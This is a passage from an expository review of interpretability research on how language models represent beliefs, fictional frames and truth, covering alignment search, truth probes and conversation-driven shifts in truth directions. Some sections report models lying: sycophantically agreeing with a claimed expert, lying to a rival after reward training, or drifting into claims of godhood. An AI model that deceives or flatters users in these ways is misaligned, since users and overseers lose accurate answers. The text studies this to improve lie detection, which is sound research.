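A language model has thousands of activations per token, and nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, *Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS), learns it:

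1. The experimenter writes down a simple algorithm that the model might be following, and works out which answer each swap should produce if it is.
2. She picks a number of directions, k, and starts with k arbitrary ones at right angles to each other. They form the columns of a matrix R.
3. For each pair of texts, she replaces the base activations with h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base). This copies the source's values along the k directions and leaves everything else alone.
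4. She lets the model finish, compares its answer with the algorithm's, and adjusts R to make the predicted answer more likely. The model's own weights never change.
5. After many repetitions, she tests the final R on new pairs of texts and counts how often the swap produces the predicted answer.

The k directions span a *subspace*, and k is its rank. Steele and colleagues found that learned directions worked much better than random or averaged ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, a swap along one random direction changed the answer to the painting's colour 58% of the time, because almost any swap carries over some of the source's colour. A direction computed from the average difference between painting and reality did no better. One learned direction raised the rate to 88%, two raised it to 97% and four to 100%. Ordinary steering along the average difference also did no better than chance, changing 48%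 of answers, while 20 random directions changed between 16% and 58%.

### A colour without a frame

Most of the evidence for the value slot comes from a companion paper on belief, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). The researchers gave models with 7 to 14 billion parameters texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models then completed a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the cup's actual color.

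Steele and colleagues trained a subspace at the colour's token to control answers about Anna's belief, then applied the same swap to questions about reality. It controlled the reality answers 89 to 95% as fully as the belief answers it was trained on, compared with about 3% for a random subspace. If the stored colour were marked as Anna's belief, the swap should have had little effect on the reality answers. Results were similar when the subspace was trained on reality questions and applied to belief questions, and when the texts described materials instead of colours.

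Even so, the colour's token does contain information about the frame. In one 7-billion-weight model, a linear probe at that token distinguished belief clauses from reality clauses perfectly. The interventions suggest that this information does not affect which colour the model outputs. Without them, an experimenter would probably have concluded from the probe that the model keeps belief and reality apart at the colour word.

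### Selecting the frame at the question

The frame does make a difference at the last token of the question. To show this, Steele and colleagues had to separate the frame from the colour, so they took their source activations from a text about a different object in a different colour, such as one where someone believes that a bowl is green. The model should answer "green" if the copied directions carried the colour, and "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if they carried the frame. The models gave the cup's believed colour every time. Likewise, when the source text was about reality, the models answered belief questions with the cup's real colour.

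The belief router and the reality router are separate subspaces. When Steele and colleagues used one in place of the other, the substitute recovered at most 28% of the effect, just under the 30% limit they had set before testing the second and third model families. When a prompt named no frame, as in "The cup is", the models gave the real colour in at least 75% of cases. Reality therefore seems to be the default, and a frame such as belief needs an extra signal to override it.

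Ablation showed that the models also rely on these directions in ordinary runs, where nothing is swapped. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and the model tended to give the real colour instead. Removing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

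### One router for several kinds of frame

In the cross-type paper, Steele and colleagues asked whether a router for one kind of frame also works for others. They trained an eight-direction subspace on, say, hypotheticals and applied it unchanged to beliefs, paintings and the past. They measured success with a transfer index:

transfer index = (cross-type − random) / (within-type − random)

Each term is the share of answers that a swap changes to the non-real colour. *Within-type* is the rate on the kind of frame used in training, *cross-type* is the rate on other kinds, and *random* is the rate for a random subspace of the same size. An index of 0 means the subspace transfers to other kinds of frame no better than a random one, and 1 means it works as well on them as on the kind used in training.

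For Qwen2.5-3B, the within-type rate was 1.00 and the cross-type rate was between 0.81 and 0.85. The random rate was between 0.28 and 0.38 across the models. With a cross-type rate of 0.83 and a random rate of 0.37, the index is (0.83 − 0.37) / (1.00 − 0.37) = 0.73. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count an index of 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism.

| Model | Cross-type rate | Transfer index | Range over three seeds |
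|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81–0.85 | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.915–0.916 | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.79–0.84 | 0.711 | 0.662–0.741 |

All three averages are above the threshold, but for Qwen and Falcon3 the range across repeated runs from different random starting points extends below it. The routers almost certainly overlap, since every rate is far above random. The claim that there is only one router is well supported for Pythia but only marginally supported for Qwen and Falcon3.

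The test result also has a simpler possible explanation. Each text gives the cup only two colours, a real one and an alternative, so a subspace that encoded only "not the real one" would transfer very well from hypotheticals to beliefs without distinguishing the two frames. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two non-real frames differ. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) gives the simpler explanation some support. It studies false-belief tasks, in which a character misses a change and so has an outdated view of the scene, and describes a general signal for such divergence rather than a mechanism specific to belief. Steering directions from other domains shifted belief answers 75 to 111% as much as directions derived from belief itself.

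However, models must have more than a two-way switch, because Qwen2.5-3B was still right at least 85% of the time when a text gave one object up to four frames, each with its own colour. Models can also handle frames inside frames, such as a painting that exists only in someone's belief. In these cases, the combined frame used the same value slot as the simple one but had its own router. The exception was possibility. After "X might believe the cup is blue", models often answered with the colour that X actually believed it to be.

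### Looking back through the text

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account of how models follow what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The model marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, and copies the markers for Carla and the cup to the token for "coffee", where they act as an *address*. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the same markers reach the question's last token and act as a *pointer*. In the first lookback, attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink's marker, "second drink". Another lookback uses that marker to fetch the word "coffee".

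The best evidence for this is an experiment in which Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token from a source run to a base run, and sometimes got an answer that was correct for neither. Suppose the base story mentions beer and then coffee, and the answer to its question is coffee. The answer to the source question is tea, the first drink in a different story. In Llama-3-70B, a swap after layer 56 changed the base answer to tea, as expected if the activations already held the word by then. But a swap between layers 34 and 52 changed it to beer, the first drink in the base story, so the activations at those layers evidently carried the drink's position rather than its name. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) qualifies this picture somewhat, proposing that models also retrieve items by matching the name in the question and by pointing directly at the item.

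On both accounts, the model stores information at the tokens where it appeared and retrieves it when a question requires it. The accounts differ on how the model distinguishes one belief from another. For Prakash and colleagues, the model looks up a belief by both the believer and the container. For Steele and colleagues, the router selects a frame, which is separate from the identity of the object. Prakash and colleagues' stories can't settle this, because each container is filled only once. Bob may not know what is in the cup, but he never has a conflicting belief about it.

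The accounts may well describe different parts of one process. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model must infer from what a character saw. Changing which painter an observer had watched changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, but adding a similar clause to a stated belief left it unchanged in at least 95%. Yet subspaces trained on one kind of belief largely controlled the other, at 74% and 79% of their range in Qwen2.5-14B. Steele and colleagues suggest that an inferred belief reaches the value slot through a lookback, while a stated belief reaches it directly. The router might be the pointer in a lookback, but testing that would require intervening on the attention mechanism, which they did not attempt.

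### Reporting a colour and reasoning from it

Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires a belief to guide a model's inferences, so controlling the model's answer to a direct question may not be enough to meet it. Steele and colleagues tested direct answers and inferences separately. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a text with a single frame and a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. They then trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change the person it named.

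| Subspace trained to change | Share of colour reports changed | Share of recipients changed |
|---|---|---|
| The reported colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 |

After the first kind of swap, the model could report that a blue cup was red and still give it to Anna, as the rule requires for blue. The separation was less complete in Falcon3-3B, where the swap for the reported colour also changed 49% of recipients. Pythia-2.8b couldn't apply the rule, so it provides no evidence either way. The figures for Qwen come from a single training run.

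Qwen applied the rule perfectly without the swap, so the experimenters created the mismatch, and it doesn't show that a model normally says one thing and believes another. Steele and colleagues' explanation is that reporting and rule-following read the same stored colour through different directions. This is still a problem for anyone trying to edit a model's beliefs, because an edit that changes every direct answer may leave the model's inferences unchanged.

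### Whether the search could find this anywhere

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, object to this whole style of research. DAS looks for a way to match a model's activations to an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted search can match *any* network to *any* algorithm. They also did this with language models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story, but a sufficiently flexible map still produced the algorithm's answer in 100% of swaps. Because such a search succeeds even on a network that has learned nothing, its success on a trained network isn't evidence of what that network has learned.

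The theorem does not cover DAS as Steele and colleagues used it, because they allowed only linear maps, which can rotate activations but not bend them. Linear maps also did better in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, where their success roughly followed the model's own ability. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so using only linear maps reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Geiger and colleagues likewise found that DAS achieved little on a small random network but more on a greatly oversized one.

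Steele and colleagues also compare every result with a random subspace and test on items that the search has not seen. New items are a fairly weak check when they all come from the same few templates, so transfer to new kinds of frame is a better one. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a flexible map failed when the test sentences contained new names, as one would expect if it had memorised its examples. Steele and colleagues' subspaces still worked on frames they had not been trained on. For instance, a subspace trained on the past changed 81 to 90% of answers about the future, compared with about 30% for a random subspace.

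The ablations are even stronger evidence because they add nothing to the model. If the search had only found directions that happen to change answers, removing them from an ordinary run should do little harm. One control did fail. Copying a belief router into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some answers in the Qwen models. Steele and colleagues attribute this to source activations that differed slightly from those the model would normally have at that point.

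### From painted cups to beliefs about the world

These findings fit the single-store hypothesis better than its rivals, although the frame affects how the model reads a value out and is not a label stored on the value. They count against a strong version of the separate-sets hypothesis, in which each frame has its own store in its own format. It is also hard to see why a model that had only context-dependent predictions would have a subspace that transfers from hypotheticals to beliefs.

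But a common format does not establish a common set of beliefs. A model could represent real and painted colours in the same format without either affecting the other. If it kept real and fictional facts in a single store, real facts should also fill the gaps that a story leaves, as London's geography does in the Holmes stories, and changing such a fact inside the model should change the story too. Steele and colleagues did not test whether models fill gaps with real facts.

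The evidence is also weakest for fiction. The cross-type experiments use paintings in place of fiction, and in all three models, subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well to other frames than the other subspaces did. A one-sentence description of a painting is also very different from a novel, in which hundreds of claims depend on one another and the opening that marks them as fiction may be many pages back.

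Model size is a further limitation. The cross-type transfer results come from models of about three billion weights, and the companion paper reports that a Qwen model of that size could not reliably keep a character's belief apart from reality, even with worked examples. The transfer tests still include belief because they measure which colour the model gives after a swap, not whether it can answer questions about both frames. Much larger models, including GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini, made no mistakes with eight objects that each had a real and a painted colour, but researchers without access to their activations cannot check whether they do the task in the same way as the smaller models.

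Most importantly, all of these colours come from the prompt. A model could not have learned in training whether this particular cup is blue, so "in reality" only introduces another claim in the text. The aether case is different because, when a model plays Darwin, the claim that light needs an aether comes from the role, but the model learned in training that the claim is false. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studies such conflicts and suggests that in many models a single direction helps determine whether the model follows the context or relies on learned knowledge. Steele and colleagues did not test whether their router is related to that direction.

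## How fictional statements score on truth probes

A model can learn in training where Surat is and that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. Researchers developed truth probes for statements about the real world. How the probes score statements about fiction can help show whether a model stores its knowledge of fiction together with its knowledge of the world.

### Building a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote thousands of simple statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and ran them through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To find where a model might represent a statement's truth, they had it judge whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, then did the same with Toronto in place of Chicago. They then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run. This pushed the model towards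 answering "TRUE" at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. They trained their probes at the end of the statement because the model has processed the whole claim by then but has not yet computed its answer.

Their simplest probe, the *mass-mean probe*, subtracts one average from another:

θ = (mean activations of true statements) − (mean activations of false statements)

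Suppose there are only two activations, and true statements average (2, 0.5) while false ones average (0, 1.5). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives θ = (2, −1), and adding a constant of −1 puts the zero point halfway between the two averages. In the larger models, probes trained by logistic regression classified statements about as well as mass-mean probes, but their directions had less effect on the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark measured this effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, a mass-mean direction trained on statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on statements about Spanish vocabulary, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression.

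The more demanding test of a probe is *transfer*, in which the experimenter trains it on one subject and applies it unchanged to another. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". Shared wording does not explain this kind of success. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words alone, using statements about cities and their negations, and tested it on negated statements about Spanish translations. The classifier scored 0.50, the rate for guessing, while the probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same test.

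Probes transferred better when the training set included opposites, such as "larger than" and "smaller than". Beijing and China are closely associated, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements might learn association instead of truth. Adding "Beijing is not in China" separates the two, because the statement is false but Beijing and China are still associated. Marks and Tegmark could not separate truth from every correlated property this way. Their statements were all simple and uncontroversial, so they concede that their probes might detect whether a statement is commonly believed or verifiable.

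### Hogwarts on a line from false to true

A probe trained on true and false statements gives every sentence a score, including "Hogwarts is in Scotland". That sentence is true with Lewis's prefix ("in the stories"). Without the prefix, Bertrand Russell would have called it false, since there is no such school, and P. F. Strawson would have called it neither true nor false.

The closest evidence on fictional statements comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. The fictional ones included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which they counted as true. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind also worked on the other four, so one trained on empirical facts also separated true statements about fiction from false ones.

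This looks like the property that Herrmann and Levinstein warned about, truth in whatever world a sentence describes. But Ying and colleagues measured AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one *from the same set*. If the AUROC is high, "Hogwarts is in Scotland" probably scores above "Hogwarts is in Wales", but it may not score as high as "Edinburgh is in Scotland". All the fictional statements could score below all the real ones without lowering the AUROC. The model could therefore still have a single store of beliefs with a separate mark for fiction.

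### A third answer

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a probe needs a third category besides true and false. They call a statement true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it above some threshold, false if that knowledge supports its negation above some threshold, and *neither* otherwise. For example, if both thresholds are 0.8 and the statement and its negation each have support of 0.5, the statement is neither. A probe with only two categories might also score it 0.5, but that score could equally mean that the probe does not work on the statement.

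They also object that researchers label training statements by what people know, although the model may never have come across the city in question. Their other objection is that researchers usually read only the last token, although the information may be strongest at an earlier one.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), receives the activations at every token. A first classifier finds the tokens that best distinguish, say, true statements from the rest. The method then discards any tokens that come before the claim is complete, so in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" only "Latvia" can count. They train a second classifier on the remaining tokens. They do this separately for true, false and neither, and convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Finally, conformal prediction uses held-out examples to decide which labels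 to keep for each statement, so that the kept labels include the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. If more than one label remains, the prediction is uncertain.

One study tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. For statements that are neither true nor false, it used generated names that exist in neither the world nor fiction, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Two-way probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false, even though conformal prediction allowed them to abstain. The sAwMIL probe did better, and it transferred best to subjects it wasn't trained on. Steering along its "true" direction also had nearly three times the effect of steering along a mass-mean direction.

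The "true" and "false" directions were nearly independent rather than opposite. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured how many independent dimensions the pair occupied and got 1.93, where 1 would mean a single line and 2 is the maximum. A statement can therefore score low for truth without scoring high for falsehood, so a low truth score alone does not show that a model disbelieves it.

sAwMIL's third signal may mostly register unfamiliar names, so it doesn't show that models treat fiction as neither true nor false. Staakess is unfamiliar to the model, but Hogwarts is one of the best-documented schools in its training text. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions that track whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. By steering along them, they could make a model refuse questions about things it recognised, or invent facts about things it didn't.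 sAwMIL's third signal could be related to these directions.

### What happens when fiction counts as true

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, by Samantha Dies and colleagues, tests familiar fiction and invented names separately. The latest version covers 21 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on the same three subjects. The method, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), measures how many real-world truths a probe or a model stops treating as true when other statements count as true.

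Dies and colleagues use five types of statement:

- **True:** "The city of Surat is located in India."
- **False:** "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic."
- **Fictional:** "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." The names come from sources such as films, games and Roald Dahl's invented words.
- **Synthetic:** "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." A program generates the names from the letter pairs found in either real or fictional names, and the researchers check that nobody already uses them.
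- **Noise:** a control with no bearing on the subject. For the probe it consists of random numbers with the same average and spread as real activations, and for prompts it consists of true statements about other subjects.

The test on the model's activations has three steps:

1. Dies and colleagues train a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from all the others, and record which held-out true statements it accepts.
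2. They change the labels so that, for example, fictional statements also count as true, and train the probe again. The model and its activations stay the same.
3. They count the true statements that the first probe accepted and the second rejects. The *retraction rate* is this number divided by the number that the first probe accepted.

If the first probe accepts 300 true statements and the second rejects 6 of them, the retraction rate is 2%. The rate uses these rejected truths to measure how far the decision boundary has to move to classify fictional statements as true.

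The test on answers does not use the probe. Dies and colleagues put 100 statements of one type into the prompt, then ask the model whether a true statement about the real world, such as the one about Surat, is true, false or neither. A retraction is a truth that the model accepts without the 100 statements but not with them. The table gives the median retraction rates across the models.

| Statements in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
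|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, built from real names | 51% | 49% |
| Synthetic, built from fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, only those true in their source | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar made-up statements changed the models' answers more than familiar fiction did, and often caused a model to stop accepting more than half of the true statements it had accepted before. The ranking was similar when prompts contained 20 or 50 statements. The difference was smaller for medical treatments.

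The probe barely changed by comparison, with retraction rates below 2% for cities, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word definitions. But the two tests changed different things, so this doesn't show that the models' beliefs were more stable than their answers. The probe test changed only the labels, and a linear probe that weighs thousands of activations can easily accept statements about Bikini Bottom as true without rejecting those about Surat. A direct comparison would require reading truth scores while the 100 statements were in the prompt, which the researchers did not do.

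The high retraction rates for answers may also be partly due to the test's design. Both "false" and "neither" count as retractions. After 100 sentences about places that do not exist, a model may choose "neither" because it would have been the right answer for all of them, much as Nguyen and Salim's models answered a question the user hadn't asked. Many of the retracted truths were also open to dispute, including the claims that Lima is in the United States (there is a Lima in Ohio) and that a violin is a string.

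A list of invented cities provides no evidence about a real city such as Surat, so a model with stable beliefs about geography should not change its answers after being given one. Yet the median model stopped treating 17% of the city statements it had held true as true after being given only accurate statements about fictional cities. The models date from February 2024 to March 2025, so newer ones may be more stable.

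### One truth direction or many

Under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition, a single belief representation should work the same way across subjects. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that truth probes fail this condition. Three models answered questions from seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. For each dataset, the researchers trained a separate probe that used the activations at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer was correct. Probes trained on one trivia dataset worked on the other trivia datasets, but most other transfers failed. Training on six datasets did not produce a good probe for the seventh.

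They compared the probes' directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones (those at right angles). Most pairs were below 0.5, while two trivia datasets reached more than 0.7. Directions with a cosine near 0.5 are not close to orthogonal, since the angle between them is about 60 degrees. In a space of 3,584 activations, the size used here, two random directions would usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found directions that were closer to orthogonal. Across five models and three sets of questions, no pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

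Ying and colleagues reply that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong measure. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. Two probes can disagree wildly about directions in which nothing varies and still classify every statement alike. They therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

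weighted similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the first activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the probes' similarity weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. In experiments, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

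Their *truthfulness spectrum* hypothesis is that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. They trained one probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. Repeating this gave five directions, at right angles to one another, that each worked well across all the datasets. After removing the directions that several subjects shared, they could still find some that worked for a single subject but performed close to chance on the rest.

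The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues asked whether a model had answered correctly. For a sum, that depends as much on the model's arithmetic as on its beliefs. Ying and colleagues mostly used finished statements, which are closer to propositions like the aether claim. In both studies, probes for plain factual recall transferred to one another.

If Azizian and colleagues are right about truth in general, a model has separate signals for separate kinds of task rather than a single belief representation. The spectrum hypothesis allows for a single representation but does not establish it. A probe trained on several subjects could look general just by adding together a separate direction for each. Transfer between subjects is better evidence of something shared, because the probe was not trained on the second subject.

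The general direction also does badly on the use condition. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Steering along subject-specific directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction included some features of flattery, which may have worsened its results on a factual test. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes.

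Probes trained on ordinary truths also transferred poorly to two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. In one, the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a *true* statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. The second result is odder, because a probe that detected only literal truth should have scored near 0 on the reversed labels, and one that detected only compliance with the instruction should have scored near 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends training probes on both compliant and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist, since in compliant contexts the correct answer and the model's answer are usually the same.

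### Truth or familiarity

True statements appear in print more often than false ones. A probe could therefore measure how familiar a statement is, or the probability the model assigns to its words, rather than whether the model believes it.

Marks and Tegmark have a good reply to the simplest form of this objection, that truth probes only detect likely text. When LLaMA-2-70B continues "The city of Paris is not in", it gives "France" a higher probability than other countries, so among negated statements the likelier ones tend to be false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated Spanish translations. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on negated statements like these, while truth probes trained on statements and their negations did well. However, steering the 13-billion-parameter model along a "likely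 text" direction also made it treat false translations as true, with a score of 0.70, not far below the 0.85 of the truth direction. This may be because they tested it on affirmative Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, provide further evidence that models represent more than the likelihood of words. They looked for directions that separate probable events from improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones, such as baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) or inside a sigh (inconceivable). In models with at least two billion weights, these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as the sentences' probabilities did. They also distinguished between sentences with the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". These directions concern plausibility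 rather than truth, and a false statement can be plausible. But tracking how likely an event is, separately from how likely a sentence is, is a step towards representing the world.

The truth signal may also exist only for familiar wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to sound like Yoda. They measured how unfamiliar the results were by *perplexity*, which is higher when the model gives the text's tokens lower probabilities. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 1/√(0.5 × 0.125) = 4.

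Across ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered text, so the decline was not due to probes failing to transfer. It also remained for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. The decline suggests that what the probes detect is tied to the form of a sentence, whereas a few typos should not change a belief. It does not show that the probes detect only familiarity, since such a probe could not separate equally garbled true and false statements at all.

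The objection that probes detect familiarity rather than truth is strongest for fiction. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in the story and also appears in a huge amount of text, while a version with the wrong hero or destination is both false in the story and rare. We would therefore expect the transfer from real facts to fictional ones that Ying and colleagues found whether the probe detected truth in the story or familiarity. Number comparisons are a better test, because "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and its reverse are presumably about equally rare. A similar test for fiction would need well-known errors about stories the model knows, such as lines that people habitually misquote.

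"Commonly believed" is harder to rule out than "frequently written", but there is some evidence against it. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate false claims that people of a historical figure's era believed from false claims that they didn't. Its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so the model does not represent the beliefs of, say, Darwin's contemporaries as simply a weaker form of truth. It could still represent what people commonly believe today that way.

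*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why truth directions arise. In the paper's simplified training data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A one-layer model first memorised individual facts, and much later began to separate true from false statements along a line, because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict what came next. If large models learn truth in this way, the direction may represent something like "this text is reliable". An accurate summary of *The Lord of the Rings* is reliable in this sense, since one correct detail about Frodo makes the next detail more likely to be correct. The same training pressure could therefore give true statements about fiction high scores without the model mistaking Mordor for a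 real place.

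## How stories and role-played conversations change truth scores

Most truth-probe experiments use single statements without preceding text. In ordinary use, a model has usually read a lot of other text first. A probe that gives the aether claim a low score in isolation might give it a high score halfway through a role-played conversation with Darwin.

### Truth scores respond to premises

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how much earlier sentences affect a truth score. They told a model that it was looking at a picture, gave it a description such as "Four children are playing in some water", and scored the claim "The children are wet". A second dataset paired answers to school science questions with relevant facts.

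In Llama2-7B, claims from the science questions had an average truth score of 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they stood alone. The average rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones. Schouten and colleagues had trained this probe only on claims without premises, so it could not have learned from its training examples to respond to premises.

A truth score should respond to relevant premises and ignore irrelevant ones. For example, a premise that children are playing in water should raise the score of the claim that they are wet, because they probably are. But replacing the premises with random characters typically moved the score about as far as the real premises had, and unrelated sentences had nearly as large an effect. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced these mistaken shifts to between 50% and 60% of the shift caused by the real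 premises.

Premises also affect the scores of later claims through the truth direction. When Schouten and colleagues moved a premise's activations in Llama2-13B along that direction towards falsehood, the scores of claims that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points. They also compared OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow users' requests). In the later layers, the tuned version's scores depended more on whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect. Such tuning may lead a model to accept what it reads as true, even when it contradicts the model's own knowledge.

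A change in a truth score after a story or conversation is not necessarily evidence that the model has a new belief about the world. Some of the change is a reasonable response to information, and some would probably occur after any text.

### Scoring both answers to a question

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the closest comparison of stories with role-play in January 2026, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

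The test questions all have yes/no answers. Some are generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and "Are you a large language model?" Others concern the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences). Each question has a reworded version with the opposite answer, so a probe cannot do well just by favouring "yes".

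Lampinen and colleagues did not wait for Gemma to answer. They wrote "Yes" as its answer in one run and "No" in another, and read the activations at that word each time. This gave them a truth score for both answers, including the one that Gemma would not have chosen. They trained the probe on generic questions and summarised its scores as a *margin*:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the other answer)

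This example uses invented scores for a set of two questions. For the question about sound, "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −3, a difference of 5. For "Are you a large language model?", "Yes" scores 1.5 and "No" scores −0.5, a difference of 2. The margin is 5 + 2 = 7. If the differences after a conversation are −4 and 1, the margin is −3. A negative margin means that the false answers score higher in total, although here the true answer to the second question still scores higher than the false one.

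The margin measures only the gap between the two answers, so it stays the same if a conversation lowers every score by the same amount. A similar shift occurred in one experiment, where the scores for both kinds of answer moved towards the non-factual side while also swapping order.

### Opposite day

In the first experiment, the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the two examples that follow, the model says that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. The gap in truth scores between factual and non-factual answers to new science questions shrank considerably after the announcement and reversed after the examples, with non-factual answers scoring higher. A direction trained on ethical questions also reversed, and both results appeared in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B as well.

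Gemma's own answers changed in the same way, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8%. The probe had probably learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally also the true one. Three short exchanges are unlikely to have made the model believe that the Earth is larger than the sun.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that a probe can track what a model says instead of what is true. In the paper's main game, a model is supposed to tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward, lied to the rival every time. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The prompt states the secret bit, so the second probe may have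 read a stored copy of it, but the information was still in the activations when the first probe failed.

Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. They trained a new probe on the generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the answers by the real facts. The expected answer is true without the prompt and false with it, so the probe can't succeed in both cases by putting a fixed weight on whether an answer is expected. It has to use something that separates true answers from false ones even when the model is supposed to give the false one.

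### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The refitted direction still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, part of a published exchange, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, written by a language model, the chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian religious traditions, and eventually describes itself as a god. In both, the margin fell below zero on questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same on generic questions.

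The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were right.

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

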